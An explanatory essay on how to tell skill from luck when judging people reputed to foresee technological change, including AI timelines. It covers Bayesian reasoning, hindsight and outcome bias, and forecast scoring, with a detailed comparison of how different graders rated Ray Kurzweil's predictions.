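# Telling skill from luck when crediting people who seemed to foresee technological change

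## Skill, luck and what a record of success can prove

People who have made correct predictions or large fortunes usually find a ready audience for their next prediction. How much attention they deserve depends on how much of their success came from an ability they still have and how much came from circumstances that will not recur. Statisticians, psychologists, investors and sports analysts have all worked on this problem, often by studying ball players and fund managers. Their methods also apply to people with a reputation for foreseeing technological change.

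Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) raise this problem in practice. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Ege Erdil, a far less famous researcher at the same company, thinks "full automation" is as likely to come before 2040 as after it, according to Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Full automation is probably harder to achieve than AGI in Hassabis's sense, so the two men may disagree less than their dates suggest. Still, a listener who cannot judge the technical arguments will be tempted to trust the more famous forecaster, and whether that is sensible depends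 on what his fame is evidence of.

Skill here means a lasting trait that makes a person more likely to be right again. Luck is the part of an outcome that does not depend on the person's skill and will not repeat reliably. In RealClearMarkets' *Trying and Failing to Untangle Skill and Luck* (2011), Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist who wrote a book on the subject, defines skill slightly differently, as "the ability to use one's knowledge effectively and readily in execution or performance". In a later interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, he gave three conditions for luck: it happens to a person or an organisation, it can be good or bad, and a different outcome could reasonably have occurred. He rejects the saying that people make their own luck, because hard work and persistence are within a person's control and he therefore counts them as skill.

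Mauboussin also tells of a Spaniard who looked for a lottery ticket ending in 48, bought it and won. The man explained that he had dreamed of the number seven for seven nights, and he mistakenly thought seven times seven was 48 rather than 49.

### Splitting the variation in outcomes

Few cases are as clear as that one. A single success does not come with its shares of skill and luck marked on it, but a large collection of results contains information about both. *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* (2024) takes over from Mauboussin a simple model in which every outcome is a sum, skill plus luck, and an observer sees only the total. If luck falls on the skilled and the unskilled alike, the spreads add up as well:

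variance of outcomes = variance of skill + variance of luck

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. An analyst can measure the variance of the observed results and can often work out how much variance luck alone would produce. In a league of evenly matched teams, for example, luck would produce the same variance as repeated coin tosses. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance gives the variance due to skill.

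Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, turned the same idea into a single number, F, the fraction of the variance in success that remains among people of equal skill:

F = (average variance of success at a given level of skill) / (total variance of success)

In what they call a "skill world", F is close to 0. People of equal skill do about equally well, and anyone who knew everybody's skill could predict their success. In a "luck world", F is close to 1, and success varies nearly as much among equally skilled people as among people in general. The quantity 1 − F is R², the share of variance in success that a perfect measure of skill would explain. Mauboussin puts tennis and running near the skill end, roulette at the luck end, and business and investing in between.

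Some variation is not clearly skill or luck. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) splits the results of a game into skill, chance moves such as a coin flip, and a remainder. In its example, the remainder comes from the players' choices in rock-paper-scissors. When judging people, it is safer to count such a remainder as luck because, like luck, it will not repeat.

F describes a whole field of activity, so nobody can use it to say that a particular founder's fortune was 40% luck. F also depends on who is competing, a point Mauboussin supports with an argument from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. No major-league baseball player has hit above .400 for a season (a hit in 40% of official attempts) since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould argued that this was because players had become better and more alike. As the spread of skill narrows, luck accounts for more of the variation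 in results, so a profession full of able people can come close to a luck world. Mauboussin sees this happening in investing.

Estimating F outside the casino is hard because skill is not directly observable. Martin and colleagues tried it on Twitter, where data were plentiful. They predicted how widely posts would spread from information available beforehand about the user, the content and past performance, and their best model explained less than half of the variance. In an earlier Twitter study they discuss, Bakshy and colleagues found that the past success of the person posting was by far the most informative predictor, yet their model explained only about a third of the variance. The unexplained part is not all luck, since a better model might capture more of it. But in simulations, Martin and colleagues found that even small errors in judging quality beforehand considerably reduce how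 accurate predictions can be. These percentages do not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive, but there too, past success can be the best single clue available and still leave most of the next result unexplained.

### Regression toward the mean

When luck has helped to make a result extreme, the next result tends to be closer to average. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) describes teams whose true ability to win has a standard deviation of 0.058. Over 74 games, luck adds a spread of the same size, so skill and luck each account for half of the variance in the teams' records. If one of these teams wins 44 of its 74 games, or 59%, the best estimate of its true strength is about 55%, halfway between its record and the average of 50%. It will probably win fewer of its next 74 games, even though it has become no worse.

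A longer record should be discounted less for luck. After 296 games, four times as many, the variance due to luck has fallen to a quarter, skill accounts for four-fifths of the total, and the same 59% implies a true strength of nearly 58%. In the model in *The fair reward problem* (2019), the part of success that comes from skill grows in proportion to the length of the record, while the part that comes from luck grows only with the square root, so a record four times as long doubles the weight of skill relative to luck. This is discouraging for people who forecast technology, because their questions can take ten or twenty years to settle and a career has room for few of them.

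A star performer can be highly skilled and still regress toward the mean. Mauboussin told Knowledge at Wharton that an outlier in sport nearly always combines great skill with great luck. The baseball players who have had hitting streaks of 30 games or more have career averages above .300, well above the ordinary, so their streaks are evidence of skill, though they exaggerate it. In RealClearMarkets, Mauboussin warned employers that a .300 hitter will go through spells of hitting .400, and that whoever hires him after one of them pays partly for luck. The warning applies equally to audiences, because forecasters are also most in demand just after a success.

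### What one success does to the odds

Regression adjusts a score. Often there is no score to adjust, only one conspicuous success, and a listener wants to know whether the person belongs among the skilled at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. In words, the probability that a successful person is skilled equals the skilled people's share of all the successes. In symbols, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

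P(skilled | success) = P(success | skilled) × P(skilled) / [P(success | skilled) × P(skilled) + P(success | unskilled) × P(unskilled)]

*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example in which half of skilled people succeed but only 5% of unskilled people do. In a group with 100 of each, 50 skilled and 5 unskilled people succeed. Since 50 of the 55 successful people are skilled, someone who succeeds is 91% likely to be skilled.

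The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable the result is if the person is skilled than if not, which here is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. The difference between the two success rates does not matter by itself. If 95% of the skilled and 50% of the unskilled had succeeded, the difference would still be 45 percentage points, but the ratio would be only 1.9, and a success would make skill just 66% likely. Making money in a year when half of all beginners do so is therefore weak evidence of skill, however large the sums.

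It is generous to assume that skilled and unskilled people are equally common. If only 1 person in 100 is skilled, then among 10,000 people, 50 of the 100 skilled people succeed, and so do 495 of the 9,900 unskilled. Most of the 545 successful people are therefore unskilled, and a success makes skill only about 9% likely. Success is still as strong evidence of skill as before, and it raises the probability roughly ninefold from the initial 1%.

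The answer therefore depends heavily on the base rate, or how common skilled predictors are before one knows anything about the individual. Mauboussin and Callahan (2024) give a rough guide from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which one participant in fifty, the so-called superforecasters, consistently predicted better than the rest. At that rate, a success with a likelihood ratio of 10 makes skill about 17% likely. The figure would change with the definition of "better", and the tournament dealt with political, social and economic events, which may require different abilities from predicting when a distant technology will arrive.

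A base rate is a starting point that sufficiently strong evidence can overturn. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies. It finds the sales growth that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, projects for itself highly improbable by historical standards, though past results don't make it impossible. For people, further successes can provide the evidence needed to overturn a low base rate. In the example with 1 skilled person in 100, a second success with the same likelihood ratio raises the probability of skill from 9% to about 50%, and a third raises it to about 91%.

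That arithmetic holds only if each success is independent of earlier ones, and in business one success often helps to produce the next. Denrell and colleagues imagine two venture capital managers. Robin's fund makes an early investment that does very well, its fame attracts better start-ups, and it keeps succeeding. Grace's fund fails for three years, then succeeds despite having poorer start-ups to choose from. In their model, skilled people have a 60% chance of succeeding at first and unskilled people 40%. An early success raises their chances of succeeding again to 70% and 59.5%. A second success therefore hardly separates the two groups, and a person with two successes is 64% likely to be skilled. If an early failure instead cuts the chances to 50% for the skilled and 5% for the unskilled, someone who fails and then succeeds is 87% likely to be skilled, which makes Grace the better hire.

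The result depends on the numbers. If the unskilled still have a 20% chance after failing, Grace's figure drops to about 63% and her advantage disappears. But the effect does seem to occur outside the model. Among Canadian hockey players who reached the National Hockey League, those the junior league had at first passed over went on to score more points and earn higher salaries than those it had picked.

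### Right, rich or early

Under Bayes' rule, a success is evidence of whatever kind of skill made it more likely, which need not be skill at prediction. A reputation for foresight may rest on having been right about the world, made money, or come early to a subject. Admirers tend to treat these as interchangeable.

Someone's past correct predictions are the most direct evidence of whether their next one will be right, because events could have refuted them and did not. Even so, a correct prediction may have been easy, or one of many the person made.

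Wealth is more indirect evidence of foresight. Elon Musk's companies have made him enormously rich, and his statements about AI get wide attention. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of them. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That did not happen, and in August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Both times Marcus, a persistent critic of such forecasts, offered to bet a million dollars against the prediction and got no reply. One missed date does not settle how good a forecaster Musk is. But his fortune supports the new prediction only to the extent that good technology forecasters are more likely than other people to get rich, and business success has many other causes.

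Someone can also see early that a subject matters and still misjudge how fast it will develop. Herbert Simon was a founding figure of AI research and won both the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a Nobel Prize in economics. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records his 1965 claim that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of any work a man can do. Simon had seen that the subject mattered decades before most people did, but he was badly wrong about the date, which is what Hassabis and Erdil disagree about.

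Founders still deserve a hearing. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little progress. Some of the leaders' accuracy may come from seeing new models before anyone else. That advantage comes with the job and can be lost on leaving it, but it is a reason to listen to them while they have it.

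Judging a person's reputation for foresight therefore starts with finding what they said before anyone knew the outcome and scoring all of it, including the misses. The next step is to compare that score with how often bold predictions about technology fail, and with how many impressive records chance alone would produce when the public hears mostly from the winners. After allowing for what business success can show and checking how recent AI forecasts have fared, a listener can decide how much the person's predicted date for AGI should change their own estimate.

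## Finding out what the person predicted before the outcome was known

The easiest sources to consult, a person's own recollection and profiles written after they became famous, are unreliable evidence of what the person predicted. Both come from people who already know how things turned out, and that knowledge distorts memory and judgement. Psychologists call this tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers and separated three forms of the bias. Each can contribute to a reputation for foresight. They are a false memory of one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), a belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"), and a belief in one's own foresight ("I knew it would happen").

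### Judging events with the ending supplied

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments in Israel in the 1970s. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes giving students short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage was about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group of students estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of these groups that sentence was false.

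Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Those told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% in the uninformed group. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, people who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more probable than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

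The ending students were told also changed which facts seemed important to them. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among students told no outcome and 4.1 among those told that the Gurkas won. A journalist looking through a billionaire's early life for signs of vision is in much the same position as the students told that the British won.

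Trying to ignore a known outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 more students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated it 9.2 percentage points more likely than the uninformed group had. In a last experiment, students guessed how uninformed students at other universities had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. People who know the outcome therefore also misjudge what others could have foreseen.

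### Remembering one's own forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, a technical report that became a journal paper the next year, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remembered their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The researchers later asked the students, who had not been warned, to recall their figures or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to say which events they believed had happened. 116 students completed both rounds.

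About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened. The proportion was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. Memory was less distorted for events that had not happened, with only 57% of students mostly remembering lower probabilities than they had given.

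The distortion could be large. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had first given an event a 10% chance remembered giving it about 58% if they believed it had happened and about 13% if they believed it had not. Students believed that one in ten of the events they had called impossible had happened, yet they remembered almost no cases in which something they had thought unlikely happened. Anyone who reconstructs a track record from memory will tend to leave out the worst misses.

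Making a forecast beforehand did little to prevent these errors. Other students, who had made no forecast, made much the same errors when they said afterwards what they would have predicted. The time between forecasting and recalling was also short in this study, whereas stories about what a founder foresaw often reach back decades.

### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

Later research suggests that hindsight bias is real but usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39, where d is the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, so the two analyses roughly agree. Both found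 larger effects with almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the bias is probably smaller for real events.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an effect of d = 0.60. In one of the failures, a 2025 paper also called *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference (pooled d = 0.12). Both failures also looked for a link with depressive symptoms, so they may be less independent than they appear. The 2021 and 2025 studies repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore an outcome, so they don't show how well people remember their own forecasts, which matters more when a founder is telling the story.

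In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce it. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to think of other explanations for what happened. Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

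Writing a hypothesis down beforehand may not change how expected the result seems afterwards. Rubin, in an online essay on preregistration (recording a research plan before seeing the results), describes a survey of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Whether they had preregistered was unrelated to how expected they found their results. A written forecast is still useful because someone can go back and read it, even if its author feels they knew the outcome all along.

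### Good results and good decisions

Someone who finds out exactly what a person predicted can still misjudge whether the prediction was sensible. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a series of medical cases. In one, a physician decides on heart surgery for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. When eight of the students were asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

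Another of their experiments is closer to investing. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, so the gamble is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, an investor who stays out of a boom for poor reasons can look wise once it collapses.

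This finding has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, an effect size of d = 1.10. When the patient made the decision, the effect was d = 0.77. Few participants thought the outcome should be ignored, which may explain part of the gap, but the effect was still d = 0.64 among the 44 who did.

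Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence about a decision when an observer has no idea what the decision-maker knew. The remedy is to find out what the decision-maker knew. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to people's intentions before anyone rated their decisions reduced outcome bias. Someone assessing a technology forecast can do something similar by reading the forecaster's original reasons before thinking about the result.

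### Recovering the claim

Checking a prediction starts with finding its earliest dated version, such as an article, a recording, a letter to investors or an archived web page. A memoir shows only what its author remembers, and a later edition of a book is little better unless it marks what has changed. If evaluators can't find an original, they should record the prediction as unverified and count it neither for nor against the person.

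The next step is to copy the prediction's exact words, including any definitions, qualifications, deadline and stated confidence. Herbert Simon's 1965 claim about machines doing all human work has a clear subject and deadline but no probability, so the entry for probability should stay blank. Anyone who decides afterwards that "will" meant 99%, or that "could" meant 50%, could bias the grade for or against the forecaster. Definitions matter for the same reason. Demis Hassabis means something specific by AGI, and a grader who later substitutes an easier or harder definition is no longer grading his prediction.

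The grader should then write down what would count as a miss, before looking at the outcome. Simon's prediction would be a miss if there was any kind of human work that machines still could not do at the end of 1985. But graders usually know the outcome already, and Fischhoff's students could not ignore such knowledge. If the prediction is obscure, a colleague who does not know what happened can write the criterion, preferably without seeing the forecaster's name.

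When judging a famous prediction, it helps to invent two or three other ways events could have gone and ask whether the same words would have fitted them. If the prediction would have looked right whatever happened, it deserves no credit. In Fischhoff's experiment, people who were given different endings to the same passage found support in it for the one they were told.

Each revision of a prediction needs its own dated entry. Elon Musk's 2026 prediction about AI, for example, does not replace the one he made in 2024. People should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but someone who postpones the predicted date every year should not be graded only on the final version.

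Finally, the grader needs to know what informed people believed at the time. The best guides are surveys, trade magazines, market prices and rival forecasts from the same year. A grader who relies on imagination instead will tend to assume that everyone saw the change coming. This hindsight bias can give a forecaster too little credit, because a prediction that experts found absurd may look obvious thirty years later. Records from the time can correct this error and the opposite one, in which admirers praise someone for repeating what most of the industry already expected.

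### How a vague remark becomes a prophecy

Buckminster Fuller, the American designer who popularised the geodesic dome, thought economic accounts should be kept in units of energy. In his book *Critical Path* (1981) he proposed a worldwide electricity grid, with prices in kilowatt-hours instead of existing currencies. Bitcoin, a digital currency, appeared in 2009, and some of its enthusiasts have credited Fuller with predicting it. They see a likeness because computers on the Bitcoin network use a great deal of electricity competing to earn new coins.

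Fuller's proposal looks much less like a prediction of Bitcoin when read in its original form. He wanted a unit of account tied to energy, but a bitcoin does not represent a fixed number of kilowatt-hours, and its price depends on what buyers will pay. He hoped to get rid of money whose value rose and fell with opinion, and Bitcoin is largely that kind of money. His energy accounting did not include Bitcoin's distinctive features, such as a fixed limit on the number of coins and a public ledger that strangers maintain without a central authority. He was also recommending how the world should keep its accounts, and he gave no date by which anyone could have judged him wrong.

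People who had already seen Bitcoin supplied the details that make Fuller's remark sound like a prediction of it. His words would have fit better if governments had issued ration cards for electricity, or a power company had sold tokens redeemable in kilowatt-hours. Others also proposed the idea. Henry Ford promoted an energy currency in 1921, and the Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the economy, proposed energy certificates in the 1930s. When an idea has circulated for sixty years, later readers can nearly always find somebody famous who voiced it.

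### Possible, popular, soon or profitable

Many disputes about old predictions are easier to settle once the grader separates four claims: that a technology is possible, that it will spread, when it will spread, and who will make money from it. A person can be right about any one of these and wrong about the rest. Engineers who said in the 1960s that airliners could fly faster than sound were right, as Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but anyone who expected supersonic travel to become ordinary was wrong. Webvan, an American company founded in the 1990s, bet that people would order groceries online. They eventually did, but Webvan went bankrupt in 2001 and other firms made the money.

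These claims also call for different knowledge. An engineer may know what is possible without knowing what customers will want, and an investor may pick the firm that comes to dominate a market without a view on how fast the technology will improve. People should therefore get credit only for the claims they made. Someone who said "AI will transform medicine" predicted that AI would be widely used there, and an early investor in a successful medical AI company has shown some ability to pick companies, but neither predicted when AI would reach a particular level of capability.

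### When to give credit for direction

Counting a prediction as a miss because its date was wrong may seem too strict, since it discards useful evidence. Suppose one person said in 1990 that most adults in rich countries would carry a networked computer in their pocket by 2005, and another said that year that nobody would ever want such a thing. The first person's date was several years too early, so a strict grader would record a miss for both, although the first person plainly understood more about the future than the second.

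The first person deserves credit for direction if the original text states the direction plainly, events could have gone the other way, and the person did not also predict the opposite elsewhere. The amount of credit depends on how many other people predicted the same thing. Its upper limit is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of being right with skill divided by the chance of being right without it. If an unskilled person would have picked the right direction half the time, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2, even if skilled people are always right.

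Opinion at the time gives a rough estimate of how often unskilled people would have been right, assuming they pick up views in proportion to how common those views are. If nine informed people in ten already expected the technology to spread, a skilled person was at most about 1.1 times as likely to be right as an unskilled one, so agreeing with the majority is almost no evidence of skill. If only one in ten expected it, a skilled person could be up to 10 times as likely to be right. A correct prediction of direction that few people shared can therefore be stronger evidence of skill than a correct date on which everyone agreed.

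This kind of credit should be recorded separately from the verdict on the date. The 1990 prediction would be recorded as "direction: right, a minority view" (if documents from the time bear that out) and "date: missed, too early". A single grade of "essentially correct" would hide the timing error, which matters most to someone asking whether AGI is three years away or fifteen, while a grade of "wrong" would hide the insight about direction. Much of the argument over how to grade the futurist Ray Kurzweil is about how generously to read predictions like this.

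It helps to record both the size of a timing error and whether the prediction was early or late. If someone's dates are regularly ten years too early, a listener can partly correct for that, but correcting is much harder if the dates are ten years early for one technology and ten years late for the next.

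## Scoring a person's whole record

An evaluator can turn a list of dated claims into a score that other people can check. The simplest score is the hit rate, the number of claims that came true divided by the number graded. It works for anyone who has made claims that could turn out false, and for most founders and futurists no better score is available. But a claim made with "probably" counts the same as one made with "certainly", and people can raise their hit rate by predicting what everyone already expects.

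### Scores for probabilities

If the person gave probabilities, evaluators usually prefer the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of claims, p is the probability the person gave to a claim, o is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not, and Σ means adding over all the claims. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

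Suppose someone makes ten claims, each with 90% confidence, and six come true. Each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every claim a 50% chance. Although the person was right more often than not, a listener would have done better to treat each claim as a coin toss than to believe the stated confidence.

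The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the person gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better on the logarithmic score. The ten claims score 0.98, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50%. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on near-certain forecasts. A miss at 99% adds 0.98 to the Brier total, only slightly more than the 0.81 for a miss at 90%. On the logarithmic score it adds 4.6 instead of 2.3, and a miss at 100% makes the total infinite. This heavier penalty suits cases where people might risk everything on a forecast, but one miss or grading error can outweigh a long record. For the short records that most public figures have, the Brier score is usually the safer choice.

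Unlike the hit rate, both scores give people a reason to announce the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes a claim has probability q but announces p should expect a Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

### Calibration and the reference forecast

To check calibration, an evaluator groups claims by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. In the example, six of the ten claims made at 90% came true, so the person was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten is a small sample, but if each claim really had a 90% chance and they were independent, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time.

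When someone gives the same probability p to every claim and a fraction h come true, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (p − h)² + h(1 − h)

For the ten claims this is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. The 0.09 comes from poor calibration, and the person could have avoided it by saying 60% each time. To reduce the other 0.24, they would have had to give high probabilities to the claims that came true and low ones to the rest. A person can therefore be well calibrated while knowing very little, like a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning.

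To show skill, a person has to beat a reference forecast, which evaluators usually express as a skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (person's Brier score / reference forecast's Brier score)

A positive number means the person beat the reference. The ten claims score 1 − 0.33/0.25 = −0.32 against a reference of always saying 50%.

For bold claims, 50% is the wrong reference because most of them fail. Suppose one bold claim in twenty comes true, so the reference forecast gives each claim 5%. If one of five such claims then comes true, the reference scores 0.183. Somebody who gave each claim 30% scores 0.170, which shows a little skill even though four of the five claims failed. Somebody who gave each claim 90% scores 0.65, which is much worse than the reference. This scoring can therefore give credit to people who take unusual ideas seriously, provided they don't present those ideas as near-certainties.

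### Ray Kurzweil's record, from 86% to 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of predictions since 1990, many with dates, and different graders have given him hit rates from 7% to 86%.

Kurzweil's own estimate of his accuracy is the highest. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gives 86%, a figure he was still quoting when he spoke to Fortune (2017), though he said he had been wrong to predict self-driving cars by 2009.

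Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, was not satisfied with the ratings he found online. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people made 531 assessments, and a second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the statements separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

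The lowest figure comes from the engineer Dan Luu, who in 2022 graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the list in support of the 86% figure. Luu found 4 of the 59 gradable claims correct, or 7%. Counting three doubtful cases as correct would raise that to 7 of 62, or 11%.

| Grader | Claims | Right | Wrong | Allowance for lateness |
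|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% (12% partly correct) | A year or two |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42%, including weakly true | 46%, including weakly false | Two years |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same | 30%, including weakly true | 57%, including weakly false | Two years |
| Armstrong's 2020 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24%, including weakly true | 67%, including weakly false | None |
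| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% | None |

All of these are hit rates, because the predictions came without probabilities. A grader could read "will" as 90% and calculate a Brier score, which would hold forecasters to the confidence their audience heard. But the score depends on the probability chosen. With six hits in ten, reading "will" as 70% gives 0.25, while 99% gives 0.39. Reporting the hit rate is safer, and if a Brier score seems useful, a grader can show it for several readings.

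### Why the graders disagree

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for his predictions and the volunteers' score. If the 12 predictions that came true late are not counted as correct, his own figure drops only to 78%. The volunteers also allowed for lateness, since Armstrong told them to grade the predictions against the world of 2011. He did this because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format.

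Kurzweil argues that late predictions should still count. He has bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. If one passes in 2033, he says, he will lose the bet but his vision will still be "essentially correct", since his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. That would earn him credit for the direction of his prediction but not for the date.

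A small margin of error on dates, set in advance, keeps trivial delays from counting as failures, and sceptics who say "not before 2030" should get the same margin. But if the deadline can keep moving, a prediction can never fail. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 the date was 2029, and Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that it is now 2032, 21 years after the original deadline.

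Most of the difference between 86% and 42% must come from how the graders read the claims and what they believed about the world in 2009. Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing, among other things, a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he rated this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk. He also said that three-dimensional chips were in common use. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie disputed this, citing a market survey's forecast that such chips would have only about 6% of the market for non-memory chips even by 2015.

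Reading predictions generously has some merit, because few people in 1999 could have described the devices of 2009 exactly. A grader who refuses to count a phone as a computer will overlook something Kurzweil got right. But audiences can rely only on a prediction's wording. Armstrong asked his volunteers to consider whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it, which is a good test of a loosely worded claim. An investor who expected computers in earrings, for example, would have backed the wrong products.

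Luu read predictions even more strictly. Kurzweil had said that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this false because only the book-sized ones had arrived. This is logically correct, but it penalises detail. A claim with four of its five parts right scores zero under this rule, but 80% if the grader scores each part separately. Partial credit is a compromise that separates near misses from wild ones. But a lenient grader can use it to move awkward misses into the middle category, so it is best to publish the score both with and without partial credit.

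The score also depends on which claims are counted. In January 2010, Kurzweil told a blogger that his book made 108 predictions for 2009 and that 102 of them, or 94%, were correct or essentially correct. By October he was counting 147 predictions from the same book for the same year, and his score was 86%. Luu's list included many predictions for 2019, which were harder because they looked twenty years ahead. Armstrong's volunteers also rated those poorly, calling only 12% of them plainly true and another 12% weakly true. If one compares only long-range predictions and doesn't count the weakly true ones as correct, the gap between Luu and the volunteers is much smaller than the gap between 7% and 42%.

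Luu thinks even 12% is too high. That figure is the share of all individual verdicts that were "true", and Luu objects that adding up verdicts is meaningless when volunteers could skip statements. Luu instead averages the verdicts on each statement, which leaves only 3 of the 105 statements, or 3%, close to "true". The objection is weak for the 2020 grading, since only four of the 34 volunteers skipped any statements and excluding them barely changed the totals. Averaging also pulls every disputed statement toward the middle. By Luu's method only 32 statements, or 30%, count as false, although 52% of the verdicts were "false". The 3% therefore measures how often the volunteers almost all agreed that Kurzweil was right.

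### Easy, linked and open claims

Easy claims can inflate a person's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. These were two separate statements on Armstrong's list, and at least one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gives the forecast a score of 50%, even though it was wrong about the only change it predicted. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly easy ones, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, which were already spreading steadily when he made the prediction.

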